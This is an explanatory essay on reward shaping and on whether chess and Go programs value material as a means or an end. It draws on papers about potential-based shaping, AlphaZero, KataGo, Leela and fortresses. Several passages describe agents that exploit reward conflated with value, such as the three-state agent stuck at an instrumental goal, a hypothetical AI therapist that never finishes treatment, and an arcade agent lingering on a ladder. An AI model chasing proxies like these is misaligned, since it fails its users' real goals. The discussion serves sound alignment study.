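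We can infer even less from moves about the reward behind them. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in the lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is always zero. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward leave the best policies unchanged, such as rewarding a chess player for winning material.

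### Paying for material without changing the best play

The obvious way to reward material, a fixed bonus for each capture, changes the best play. Abel and Herrmann give the example of a chess program that receives "breadcrumbs" on top of the reward for the result: 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. A player who captures a queen and six pawns and then draws gets 1.1, more than the 1 for a quick checkmate without captures. An even trade of queens also adds 0.5, because nothing is deducted for the lost queen.

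Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks any function Φ that gives each position a number, called its *potential*. A move from position s to position s' then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. AlphaZero doesn't discount its reward, so γ is 1 and the bonus F is the change in potential. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the reward leaves the best policies unchanged for any Φ.

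Take Φ to be a tenth of White's lead in material, and set it to zero when the game is over. In an invented game, the bonuses are:

| Event | White's lead | Φ afterwards | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wins a knight | 3 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| White makes a quiet move | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| White gives up a rook for an attack | −2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| White gives checkmate | game over | 0 | +0.2 |

The bonuses add up to zero, so White's total reward is the +1 for the win. White received a bonus for gaining the knight, nothing for keeping it, and a penalty for losing the rook. With a discount factor slightly below 1, even keeping the knight would bring a small penalty. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 0.3 results in a penalty of 0.003 on each quiet move.

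The sum comes out this way because each potential appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N−1)] = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials of the states between the start and the finish cancel. No move can change the starting potential, Φ(s₀), so Φ(s₀) has no effect on how plans rank.

The final potential Φ(s_N) needs more care in games. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why with an example that has two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent one step from either ending, in a state with a potential of zero, gets 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the good one, so it chooses the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. In chess, if the final position kept its material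 potential, a stalemate with a lead of 12 points would earn 1.2 and a checkmate with level material only 1. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential of every final position to zero, as in the table. The last step then subtracts whatever shaping reward the player has collected for its lead.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, goes through a proof that considers one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to come after move a in position s, with best play afterwards. Adding the bonus changes this to

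Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every move in the same position loses the same amount of value, so their order stays the same. If two moves are worth 0.85 and 0.10 and the position has a potential of 0.5, their new values are 0.35 and −0.40, and the gap is still 0.75. The equation holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

Klassen uses a bicycle on a short road to show how a bonus can go wrong. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal but nothing for steps away from it, going forward and back earns 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the rider can repeat this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 at each stage of the road, the step back also subtracts 3. The round trip then totals −2, as it did without any bonus.

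These proofs assume a single player, but chess has an opponent. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu et al., 2014) extends the result to games with several players. Bonuses of this form don't change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added bonus is guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged in every environment, though one may still do so in a particular game. If the capture bonuses in the lecture were a tenth as large, a player could hardly collect enough of them in a game to outweigh the difference between a certain win and a certain draw. They could still change the choice between two moves with nearly equal chances of winning.

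The best potential for learning is V*. Klassen notes that it makes learning easy because the reward to come is then zero in every position under best play. In chess, a move that turned a win into a draw would immediately earn a reward of −1, so the program would no longer have to trace the draw back through forty moves. Even a rough estimate based on material would give the program earlier feedback.

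Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* connects this with the advice to put a queen's worth into the initial value function instead of the reward. Wiewiora proved that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that has no bonuses but starts with the potential as its value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, the two learners also behave identically. A designer can therefore express the same knowledge about queens as a starting estimate or as a bonus, provided the bonus rewards only changes in the potential.

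### Reading a value once and collecting it on every move

Chess search turns out to treat its value function in much the same way. Suppose a planner collected the change in V along each line it examined, with no discount. For a line that stops at an unfinished position, the changes add up to

V(leaf) − V(root).

If the line reaches the end of the game, the total is z − V(root), where z is the actual result. V(root) is the same for every line, so dropping it doesn't affect which move comes out best. This leaves the ordinary rule of AlphaZero and Stockfish, which score a finished game by its result and an unfinished one by the value function.

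The shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that this search finds the best move, because the theorem requires a potential of zero at the end, and a search that stops early leaves V(leaf) in the sum. Grześ observes that planning with shaped rewards needs a potential at the last position, and that the proof of unchanged policies then holds only as the planning horizon grows without limit. The capture of the free rook was an example of this. A leaf planner can therefore choose a bad move because its estimates are wrong, but it can't gain anything by staying in a highly rated position.

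An agent can depart from pursuing the goal when it receives the value estimate itself as a reward. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls this *direct* reward shaping. At each step the agent receives the current level of the potential Φ, here the value estimate, whereas potential-based shaping rewards an improvement in Φ.

Suppose the network values White's position at 0.95, and White can checkmate on the next move. White could instead make 20 waiting moves, each leading to a position that the network also values at 0.95, without repeating any position often enough for a draw. Three agents would score these options as follows.

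| How the agent uses the value | Checkmate now | 20 waiting moves | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads it once, at the leaf | 1 | 0.95 | Checkmate |
| Collects the change on each move | 0.05 | 0 | Checkmate |
| Collects the full value on each move | 1 | 19 | Waiting |

The leaf planner compares 1 with 0.95 and plays the mate. For an agent that collects the change, the difference is also 0.05, because the mate earns 1 and loses the potential of 0.95. The agent in the last row earns 20 × 0.95 = 19 by waiting. It would earn even more by waiting as long as the rules allow and then playing the mate. With 49 waiting moves before the mate, it earns 47.55, and if it has a spare pawn move, it can restart the fifty-move count.

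All three agents have the same value function, which may be an excellent forecast. The last agent goes wrong because it counts a single future win again on every move. Discounting hardly helps, because waiting even one move increases the agent's total reward unless a reward on the next move is worth less than about a twentieth of the same reward now.

AlphaZero's search visits thousands of leaves but averages their values, so a thousand positions valued at 0.95 can't outscore a certain win. After each move, the program compares the available moves afresh, without adding the values of earlier positions to their scores.

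### How little value in the reward does harm

The agent in the last row replaced its reward with the full value at every step before the end. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied what happens when only a little value gets into the reward. They call an agent misaligned when its behaviour serves its user's real goals badly.

They write r for the true reward, which expresses what a person wants for its own sake, and r̂ for the reward the agent actually maximises. The agent's reward *conflates* reward and value if

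c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. With β = 0.05, the agent's reward is 95% true reward and 5% value. The constants c and k allow for rescaling, because multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change which policy has the highest average.

Their example has three states and no final one, so the agent goes round indefinitely and the aim is the highest average reward per step:

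- In the *common state*, the reward is 0. An agent that chooses "move" gets out with a small probability ε and otherwise remains there.
- At the *instrumental goal*, the reward is −1. The agent can stay as long as it likes or move on with certainty.
- At the *terminal goal*, the reward is a large number M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The instrumental goal is purely a means. It costs something to be there, but it is the only route to M.

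With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 99 in those 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible rate. An agent that stops at the instrumental goal earns the worst possible rate, −1 per step.

Because the process never ends, V* measures how much more reward a state leads to than the long-run average. Setting the common state's value to 0, the equations in the longer version that Marklund and colleagues released in 2025 give the other values. The terminal goal is worth 100 − 0.97 = 99.03, and the instrumental goal is worth 99.03 − 1 − 0.97 = 97.06. Being one step away from the reward is nearly as valuable as having arrived. Mixing in 5% of these values gives the agent's reward:

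| State | True reward r | Value V* | 0.95r + 0.05V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

Staying at the instrumental goal now yields a reward of 3.90 per step. Going round averages (3.90 + 99.95)/102, or 1.02 per step. The agent that maximises this reward therefore stays where it is and gets −1 per step by the true measure, even though the terminal goal still has by far the highest reward. No policy can spend more than one step in 102 at the terminal goal, so the 100 there averages only about 1 per step, while the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step.

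With these numbers, the agent switches at a β of about 0.0203. Below that value it still goes round and loses nothing, but above it the true average drops abruptly from 0.97 to −1.

Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises r̂ earns an average true reward of −1. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², or M > 3,600 when β = 0.05. These bounds are sufficient but not necessary, since maximising r̂ already fails at M = 100 in the calculation above.

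### Learning a reward from people's choices

Value can get into a reward unintentionally. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. To help her, the assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

The same difficulty arises in a common method of learning rewards, in which people compare pairs of short sequences of behaviour. The method assumes that people tend to prefer the sequence with the higher total reward, but they also consider the state in which a sequence ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore model the appeal of a sequence as its total reward plus the value V* of its last state. The probability of choosing one sequence over another is σ(difference in appeal), where σ converts any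 number into a probability.

In chess, a person might compare two single moves from the same position. One wins a rook and leads to a position worth 0.6, and the other leads to a position worth 0.1. Neither move earns any reward, because the game isn't over. Under the model, the person chooses the move that wins the rook with probability σ(0.5), or 62%. A method that attributes this preference entirely to reward treats the position with the rook as 0.5 more rewarding in itself.

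The learned reward equals V* plus a constant if every comparison shows two single steps from the same state, the comparisons link all the states, and the data are unlimited (Theorem 2). The mistake is then complete, with β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01, so even a modest final reward is enough to trap it. Longer sequences include more of the actual rewards, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still trap the agent in the paper's example.

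Learning the *advantage* of each action instead would avoid the problem in principle. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and others on this quantity, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. The best action has an advantage of zero, so an agent can't build up reward by standing still. Using the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. In experiments on tasks that end, however, agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

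### Which of the conditions hold in chess

Marklund and colleagues expect severe effects in environments where high-reward states are hard to visit often and the agent can spend much of its time in states with high value but low reward. Their example is an imaginary AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure. The therapist can do this repeatedly, but a cured patient leaves. If short periods of resistance earn reward, the therapist may never move on to longer ones. Marklund and colleagues also mention an arcade game in which a trained agent stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

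Their theorem covers only the three-state example. They leave a general version for future work and think real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of conflation. The therapist example is a plausible extension of their argument, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Chess has the first property in an extreme form, because a win is rewarded once and ends the game. It has the second to a considerable degree, because a player with an extra queen can often make many safe moves that all receive zero reward. The drawing rules eventually limit this, and a player who waits too long gets a draw rather than the worst possible result, so the penalty is milder than in the example.

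AlphaZero and Stockfish have no reward that treats a means, such as material, as an end. They use V only to score leaves and never give it as a reward after each move, so a network can put an enormous weight on material without creating any incentive to collect that value repeatedly.

A programmer could supply the missing condition by training a new program on a reward that adds 95% of the true reward to 5% of the existing network's value. In the position worth 0.95, each waiting move would then earn 0.0475, and 20 of them would earn 0.95, as much as checkmate. Since the program could usually wait and still give mate afterwards, delaying by even one move would usually increase its total reward.

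## What do programs do when more material no longer helps them win?

A program that treated material as an end would keep seeking it after it stopped being useful for winning. Material can stop being useful because the game is already won, the defender has a fortress, or the rules have changed. Game-playing programs have faced all three situations, and the simplest example of the first comes from Go.

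### Points to spare in Go

Go players place stones to surround territory. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player receives a compensation called *komi*, typically 7.5 points. The player with more points wins, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty.

AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning, not the margin of victory. When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played what Go players call slack moves, which gave away points a human professional would have kept. In May 2017 it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.

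If one move gives a 95% chance of winning with an expected margin of half a point, and another gives a 93% chance with an expected margin of 20 points, AlphaGo would choose the first. It could also play slack moves that give up points without improving its chance of winning. When dozens of moves each have about a 99% chance of winning, the differences between its estimates are smaller than their errors, so the number of points hardly affects which move it chooses.

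AlphaGo stopped seeking territory when more of it no longer improved its chances of winning, which is how a means should behave in the usefulness test. The result is striking because the final count of points decides a game of Go, so territory is more closely tied to winning than material is in chess.

Slack moves are a nuisance for people who use a program to study their own games. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that learns by AlphaZero's method but also tries to win by more points. Wu gives human game analysis and handicap games as the reasons. KataGo's search maximises the expected value of

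u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin. The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the margin that the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points matter. Wu used 0.5 for c at first and 0.4 after two days of training. The arctan flattens out far from x₀, so the program gains little from chasing a huge but unlikely margin.

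The table shows the results of this formula for the two moves above, with b = 19, c = 0.4 and a predicted margin of 10 points. For simplicity, the score term uses each move's expected margin as if it were certain.

| Move | Chance of winning | Margin | Win term | Score term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 95% | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.78 |
| Ambitious | 93% | 20 | 0.86 | +0.12 | 0.98 |

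KataGo chooses the ambitious move, and in this example it would do so even if that move's chance of winning were only 84%. But no number of points can make a certain loss worth more than a certain win, because a certain win is worth at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and a certain loss at most −0.6.

Points are an end for KataGo, though a minor one. Between two moves with the same chance of winning, it chooses the one that leads to more points, because Wu added points to the definition of success. KataGo counts points only once, when the game ends, so it gains nothing by holding a lead for longer.

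KataGo also uses points as a means of training its network, which learns to predict the final margin and who will own each part of the board, as well as the winner. In two-day training runs, a version without these extra predictions was 190 Elo weaker. Wu argues that the ownership targets show directly which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas the network would have to infer this from a win or loss alone. But only the score term in the search makes the program choose moves to gain more territory.

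### Drifting in won positions

Chess programs can also play aimlessly when every move looks like a win. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the searchless network that Lomasov and colleagues later probed. It learned to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of each legal move, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess.

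Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores into percentages with the formula

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · centipawns)).

A lead of 900 centipawns, about a queen, becomes 96.5%, and a lead of two queens becomes 99.9%. Every forced mate counts as 100%, however long it takes. The researchers then divided the scale into 128 equal intervals and trained the network to predict the right one. The top interval starts at 99.2%, or a lead of about 13 pawns. All positions above that level get the same training label, whether the player has another queen, a mate in one or a mate in ten.

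In a game against a human rated 2145, a smaller version of the network could force mate in three moves but chose a move that forced mate in five. The slower mate would still win if the network carried it out, but the network has no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on a different mate each turn, and every extra move is another chance to make a mistake. Ruoss and colleagues report that their program sometimes failed to take a practically guaranteed win. They think this may partly explain why its rating was only 2299 against other programs, which play on in lost positions that humans tend to resign.

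The remedy was a tie-breaking rule. If both the network and Stockfish rate the network's top five moves above 99%, the program plays the one Stockfish rates highest. A second rule compensates for the missing game history by resetting a move's estimate to 50% if it would repeat the position for the third time.

In these positions, the network's labels were the same with or without another queen, so they gave it no reason to keep capturing pieces. A network that valued material for its own sake would have had such a reason. The labels ignore extra material only at the top of the scale. In closer positions, an extra piece still raises the label.

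The problem is older than neural networks and can also affect programs that search. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes how Rybka 2.1c, the highest-rated chess program of 2006, played the ending of king and rook against king. When it searched four or more half-moves deep without endgame tables, it gave every winning position in this ending the same score, 4.92 pawns. With a search of ten half-moves, it failed to mate within the fifty-move limit in 19 of 100 games against perfect defence, all from positions where it could force mate in 16 moves. With a search of only two half-moves, its scores rose as a game went on, and it won every game from randomly chosen positions.

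Rybka gave checkmate when its search reached one. Keeping its rook gave it no reason to avoid mate, because it kept the rook after every reasonable move, though an observer might have concluded that keeping the rook was its only aim. Its evaluation did not measure progress towards the win. Guid and Bratko argue that an evaluation has to do this as well as recognise that a position is won. Rybka's program included the fifty-move rule, but its limited search could detect the approaching draw too late.

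Leela's developers found a more general remedy that doesn't need a second engine. They added a third output to the network, the *moves-left head*, which predicts how much longer the game will last. When Leela is winning, its search gives a small bonus to moves that should end the game sooner, and when it is losing, to moves that should prolong it. A cap on the bonus keeps it from outweighing a real difference in value. If the cap were 0.03, for example, a move worth 0.98 that should win in 30 half-moves would beat another worth 0.98 that should take 80, but a move worth 0.90 could not beat either.

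Leela now slightly favors faster wins, even though the reward for a win is still +1 however long it takes. Speed plays the same role here as points do in KataGo, except that Leela's developers wanted it mainly because it helps turn won positions into wins.

### Taking a queen and losing the win

Extra material is unnecessary in a won game, and taking it can throw the win away if it lets the opponent set up a fortress. Guid and Bratko begin with a position in which Black is losing and offers a queen that White's knight can take. If White takes it, Black recaptures with a pawn and then closes the rest of the board, so White has a queen against a bishop but cannot get through. White could have won by declining the queen and going after a pawn on the edge of the board.

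All the leading engines of the time took the queen. Rybka scored the resulting fortress as a lead of 6.74 to 6.80 pawns at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. The position comes from a 1970 game between A. Petrosian and Hazai, and *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that Petrosian fell for the trap too. He presumably took the queen because he expected to win with it, and the engines may have taken it for the same reason.

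Guid and Bratko noticed that in most won positions an engine's score rises as the search gets deeper, because the program finds further gains, but in a fortress the score stays flat. They tested Rybka and another engine, Houdini, on 12 fortresses from an endgame manual, and in all 12 both engines' scores remained practically the same from some depth onwards. These flat scores were evidence that the extra material was useless, but the engines had no rule for acting on it.

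Flat scores alone don't prove that a position is a fortress, since the old version of Rybka gave equally flat scores in the rook ending, which is a win. Guid and Bratko also discuss a position that looks like a fortress but isn't, because White can break through by giving up two of three remaining pawns. In its normal mode, Rybka did not recommend the first of these sacrifices even at a depth of 30 half-moves. When they made it calculate an exact score for every legal move, the sacrifice became its first choice at a depth of 17. Rybka therefore missed the sacrifice partly because its search skips unpromising moves, not only because of the value it put on pawns.

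The engines in this study had handwritten evaluations. Rybka's weight for a queen would have stayed the same however many fortresses it drew, just as the piece term in Samuel's checkers program could not change however many games it lost. A learned evaluation can change, so fortresses are a better test of AlphaZero.

### Retraining AlphaZero on fortresses

In 2017 the physicist Roger Penrose publicised a chess position meant to show a difference between human and computer thinking. White has a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a lead of 29 points. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares.

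Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 positions of this kind, including variations on Penrose's idea, other blocked positions and fortresses from earlier studies. Most are draws, and a few are wins or losses. A program counts as solving a position if its estimate after a search is close to the true result. A version of AlphaZero with a shortened training run solved 3.64% of the positions, or about two.

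The researchers then trained AlphaZero again and started half of its games against itself from test positions, without telling it the solutions. It now solved 51 of the 53. When they also varied how close the starting positions were to a draw under the fifty-move rule, it solved all 53.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In another comparison from the same study, an ordinary AlphaZero with the full training run and the same amount of search scored 40.88%. With either baseline, the retrained program solved most of the positions that the ordinary one had missed. This is close to the retraining test for an end. AlphaZero's estimates changed accordingly once it had played games in which a huge material advantage led only to a draw, so they had been wrong forecasts that training could correct rather than a fixed preference.

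However, AlphaZero's learning was narrow. In one experiment, the researchers trained the program on 36 of the positions, picked at random, and tested it on the other 17. It solved 15 of them (88.24%). In another, they held back the original Penrose position and all its variations, and trained AlphaZero on the remaining 36 positions. It solved only two of the 17 it had not seen (11.76%). It had learned to recognise particular kinds of blocked position, but there is little sign that it had learned a general rule that pieces are worthless if they can't get out.

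Before the extra training, the network without search wrongly predicted a win for White in the Penrose position, where White has only four pawns. Search changed the estimate to a loss for White, which was also wrong. In a similar position where Black is a knight and three bishops ahead, the network again predicted a win for White, and search corrected the estimate to a draw. A network that simply overrated material would have favoured Black both times. These positions look nothing like the games AlphaZero had learned from, so its first estimates there may have meant very little.

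### Does Stockfish have a limit for material?

On the same 53 positions, Stockfish 15 solved 56.6% with 20 minutes a move, compared with 45.28% for the fully trained AlphaZero with a search of 100 million simulations. Stockfish 8, which had no neural network, solved 32.23%. Many other parts of the program changed between these versions, so the network may not account for the whole difference.

Zahavy and colleagues also added and removed pieces in the Penrose position and recorded how a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program, evaluated the resulting positions. The table shows some of these variations. Every position is a draw. In each, White has the same four pawns, and Black has the same five locked pawns in addition to the pieces listed. Points are based on the standard piece values.

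| Black's other pieces | Black's lead in points | Stockfish's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Draw |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Black is winning |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Draw |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three more pawns | 26 | Draw |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four more pawns | 27 | Wrong |

Zahavy and colleagues suggest from cases like these that engines misjudge such positions above some threshold of material. A simple threshold doesn't fit the results, since Stockfish recognised the draw with a lead of 23 points but not with one of 22, and gave different verdicts on two positions with a lead of 26. The number of bishops fits better. A second bishop gives Black many more moves, so the search takes longer to show that none of them achieves anything.

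The last row is the best evidence that material itself had some influence. The fourth extra pawn stands behind the other three and can't move at first, so it adds a point of material but few new possibilities. Yet adding it changed the verdict from correct to wrong. This evidence is limited, because the pawn could later delay a draw under the fifty-move rule, and because these are brief comments on single positions.

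An overestimate of this kind would be a preference for material only if it persisted despite evidence that the material was useless. Stockfish's high estimate fell in the variations where its search could establish the draw. Where the search could not, Stockfish had only the network's estimate, and in such positions a preference for material and a mistaken estimate of its usefulness predict the same moves.

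### Leela and later engines

The evidence about Leela is mixed. In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson collected fortresses and altered them by adding or removing pieces. According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best Leela network he tested did not solve them all after a million simulations. Often Leela had not explored the right move enough, and it did better when he made it consider several of its top moves. In other cases it found the right move but misjudged the position, so inferring a program's estimate from its moves can mislead.

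Leela seems to handle fortresses better in its tournament games. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal*, a report on Leela's match against Stockfish, credits Leela's defence with "a subtle appreciation of fortresses". *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which CF-240M, a newer network from the Leela project, finds the only move that reaches a fortress and evaluates the position as drawn. The paper presents this as an idea that eludes the top minimax engines. The position is a single hand-picked example, but it shows that a learned evaluation can score a fortress as a draw.

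Programmers can also add code to detect fortresses, as they did in Crystal, a version of Stockfish. With two minutes a move, Crystal solved 54.48% of the 53 positions and Stockfish 15 solved 42.3%. With 20 minutes, the gap almost disappeared, at 58.49% to 56.6%. According to a discussion of the LessWrong post *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, Stockfish itself lacks such code because fortress detection has not been worth the added complexity. One participant expects that fixing this weakness would make Stockfish slightly weaker overall.

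If so, an engine could go on overrating material in fortresses because its developers care about winning. Fortresses are rare, and a change that helps in them but slows the search everywhere else would lose more games than it saved. The comparison with Crystal is from 2023. Stockfish's developers have since trained its network on far more positions evaluated by Leela, so it may have learned to evaluate fortresses as Leela's networks do.

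### When the rules change

Changing the rules can change a piece's value in every position at once. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev and colleagues trained AlphaZero separately on several variants of chess. In torpedo chess, a pawn can advance two squares on any move, not only its first. In another variant, pawns can move sideways as well as forward. AlphaZero's queen was worth fewer pawns in both variants than in ordinary chess, where it was worth 9.5.

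We would expect this if the weights reflect usefulness. A pawn that moves faster is more likely to become a queen, and one that can step sideways is harder to block. The queen's lower number doesn't necessarily mean that the queen became less useful, because values are measured in pawns and the pawn improved.

Training on the new rules produces values suited to them. AlphaZero's chess network has no input that indicates which rules apply, so without retraining it would keep its old values.

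The single-weight model of material shows how a trained network would adapt if its training continued. For the strong player, the weight settled at 0.37, so the model's estimate for a side that is a knight up is 0.80. Suppose the game becomes give-away chess, and the side with the extra knight loses every time. The first loss lowers the weight by only 0.019, because tanh is flatter when the estimate is far from zero. The steps get larger as the estimate falls, and the weight becomes negative after the thirteenth loss. Until then, the model still scores an extra knight as an advantage.

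A network with millions of weights would adapt differently, and its own play would change during training, but the order would be similar, with the rules changing first, then the results, and then the weights.

Researchers have used Chess960 to test networks without retraining, but it can't show this delay because the shuffled pieces move and capture as usual, so a rook remains roughly as useful as before. Lomasov and colleagues write that the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues falls towards amateur level in Chess960, while Mészáros and colleagues found that a similar network kept its Lichess rating. Poor play there would be evidence that a network is unfamiliar with the positions, not that its piece values are outdated.

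Some networks, such as KataGo's, can adapt at once. Wu varied the rules from game to game during training and included them in the network's input, together with the komi. Suppose Black has five more points on the board than White near the end of a game. Black is losing by 2.5 points if the komi is 7.5, but winning by 4.5 if it is 0.5. KataGo's network can give these two positions different values without any change to its weights, because it has learned how the value of a lead depends on the komi.

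## Can a learned preference for safety override a win the network has found?

A network that still scores pieces by the old rules has had no chance to learn the new ones. Studies of Leela's network have found a different error, in which the network seems to work out a winning move but then chooses a safer one. Safety is only a means of winning, so the network seems to put the means ahead of the end. Whether it does depends on how much of the win it had worked out and which of its two outputs favored the safer move.

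### Future moves inside the network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela's network without its search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check what information it holds at a particular square.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning first move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. They wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

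The researchers' main method was *activation patching*. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed, where the winning move worked less well. Then they repeated the first run, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If this made the correct move less likely, the original activations for that square held information the network was using. The researchers chose alterations that hardly affected the weaker network, so that the test would pick up more than simple rules of thumb.

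Patching the square where the player's second move would land (h4 in the example) at layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square unconnected with the solution or the alteration would cut it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a connection in layer 12 that often carries information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, switching off this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read where the second move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

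The network's choice in these puzzles depends partly on possible future moves. Jenner and colleagues selected positions where look-ahead was likely, so they can't say how much it matters in ordinary ones. They also followed only one line of play, so they don't know whether the network compares several lines, as a search does.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network one layer at a time. To read a move choice from a middle layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed what was left to the policy head, which gave a probability for each move as if the network ended at that layer. When they played these shortened networks against each other, the rating rose from 351 for the input alone to 1670 for the second-to-last layer and 2268 for the full network.

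In many puzzles, the correct first move was the top choice at some middle layer but not at the output. The researchers call these *forgotten puzzles*. Using nearly the same selection as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so the network could follow up the correct first move even when it didn't choose it.

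The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that the player's material balance falls below its starting level at some point. It ends in checkmate in 45.6% of them, and about half of these are mates in two. The correct first move is usually a capture, a check or both, but the network prefers a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. The table shows three examples, and its last two columns give the value head's estimate of the chance of winning after each move.

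| Correct move | Its highest probability in a middle layer | Its final probability | Move the network prefers | Win chance after correct move | Win chance after preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen capture that forces mate in two | 88% | 6% | Queen retreats | 99.8% | 0.3% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins a queen | 83% | 32% | King steps aside | 99.5% | 0.9% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 88% | 12% | Rook gives check | 97.9% | 0.8% |

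Stockfish rates the preferred move as losing in the first two positions and about equal in the third, so two of the three choices fail even when judged as cautious play.

A correct answer in a middle layer doesn't prove that the network calculated it. Early layers favour almost any capture, so they sometimes pick a winning one by luck. In the first example, the correct move had a probability of 46% after the first layer, probably because it takes a piece. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the player's second move was again unusually important, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

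Their most direct test used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the network still ranked the correct move first at the second-to-last layer. Switching off the connection in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, while switching off all the other connections in the same part of the network did so in only 9.8%. Also switching off a similar connection in the next layer raised the first figure to 44.4%. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds, since the information can travel by other routes. The network had evidently worked out at least part of the win in a substantial share of these puzzles, but the share among all 8,648 is unknown.

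### From attack to caution

To find out what replaced the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which features each layer's choice of move tends to increase. For a feature c, such as king safety, the preference of layer ℓ in position s is

Δc(ℓ) = Σ p(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)],

where p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. Suppose a sacrifice lowers king safety by 40 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 75% and the quiet move 25% has a preference of −30 + 5 = −25. If a later layer reverses the probabilities, its preference is −10 + 15 = +5.

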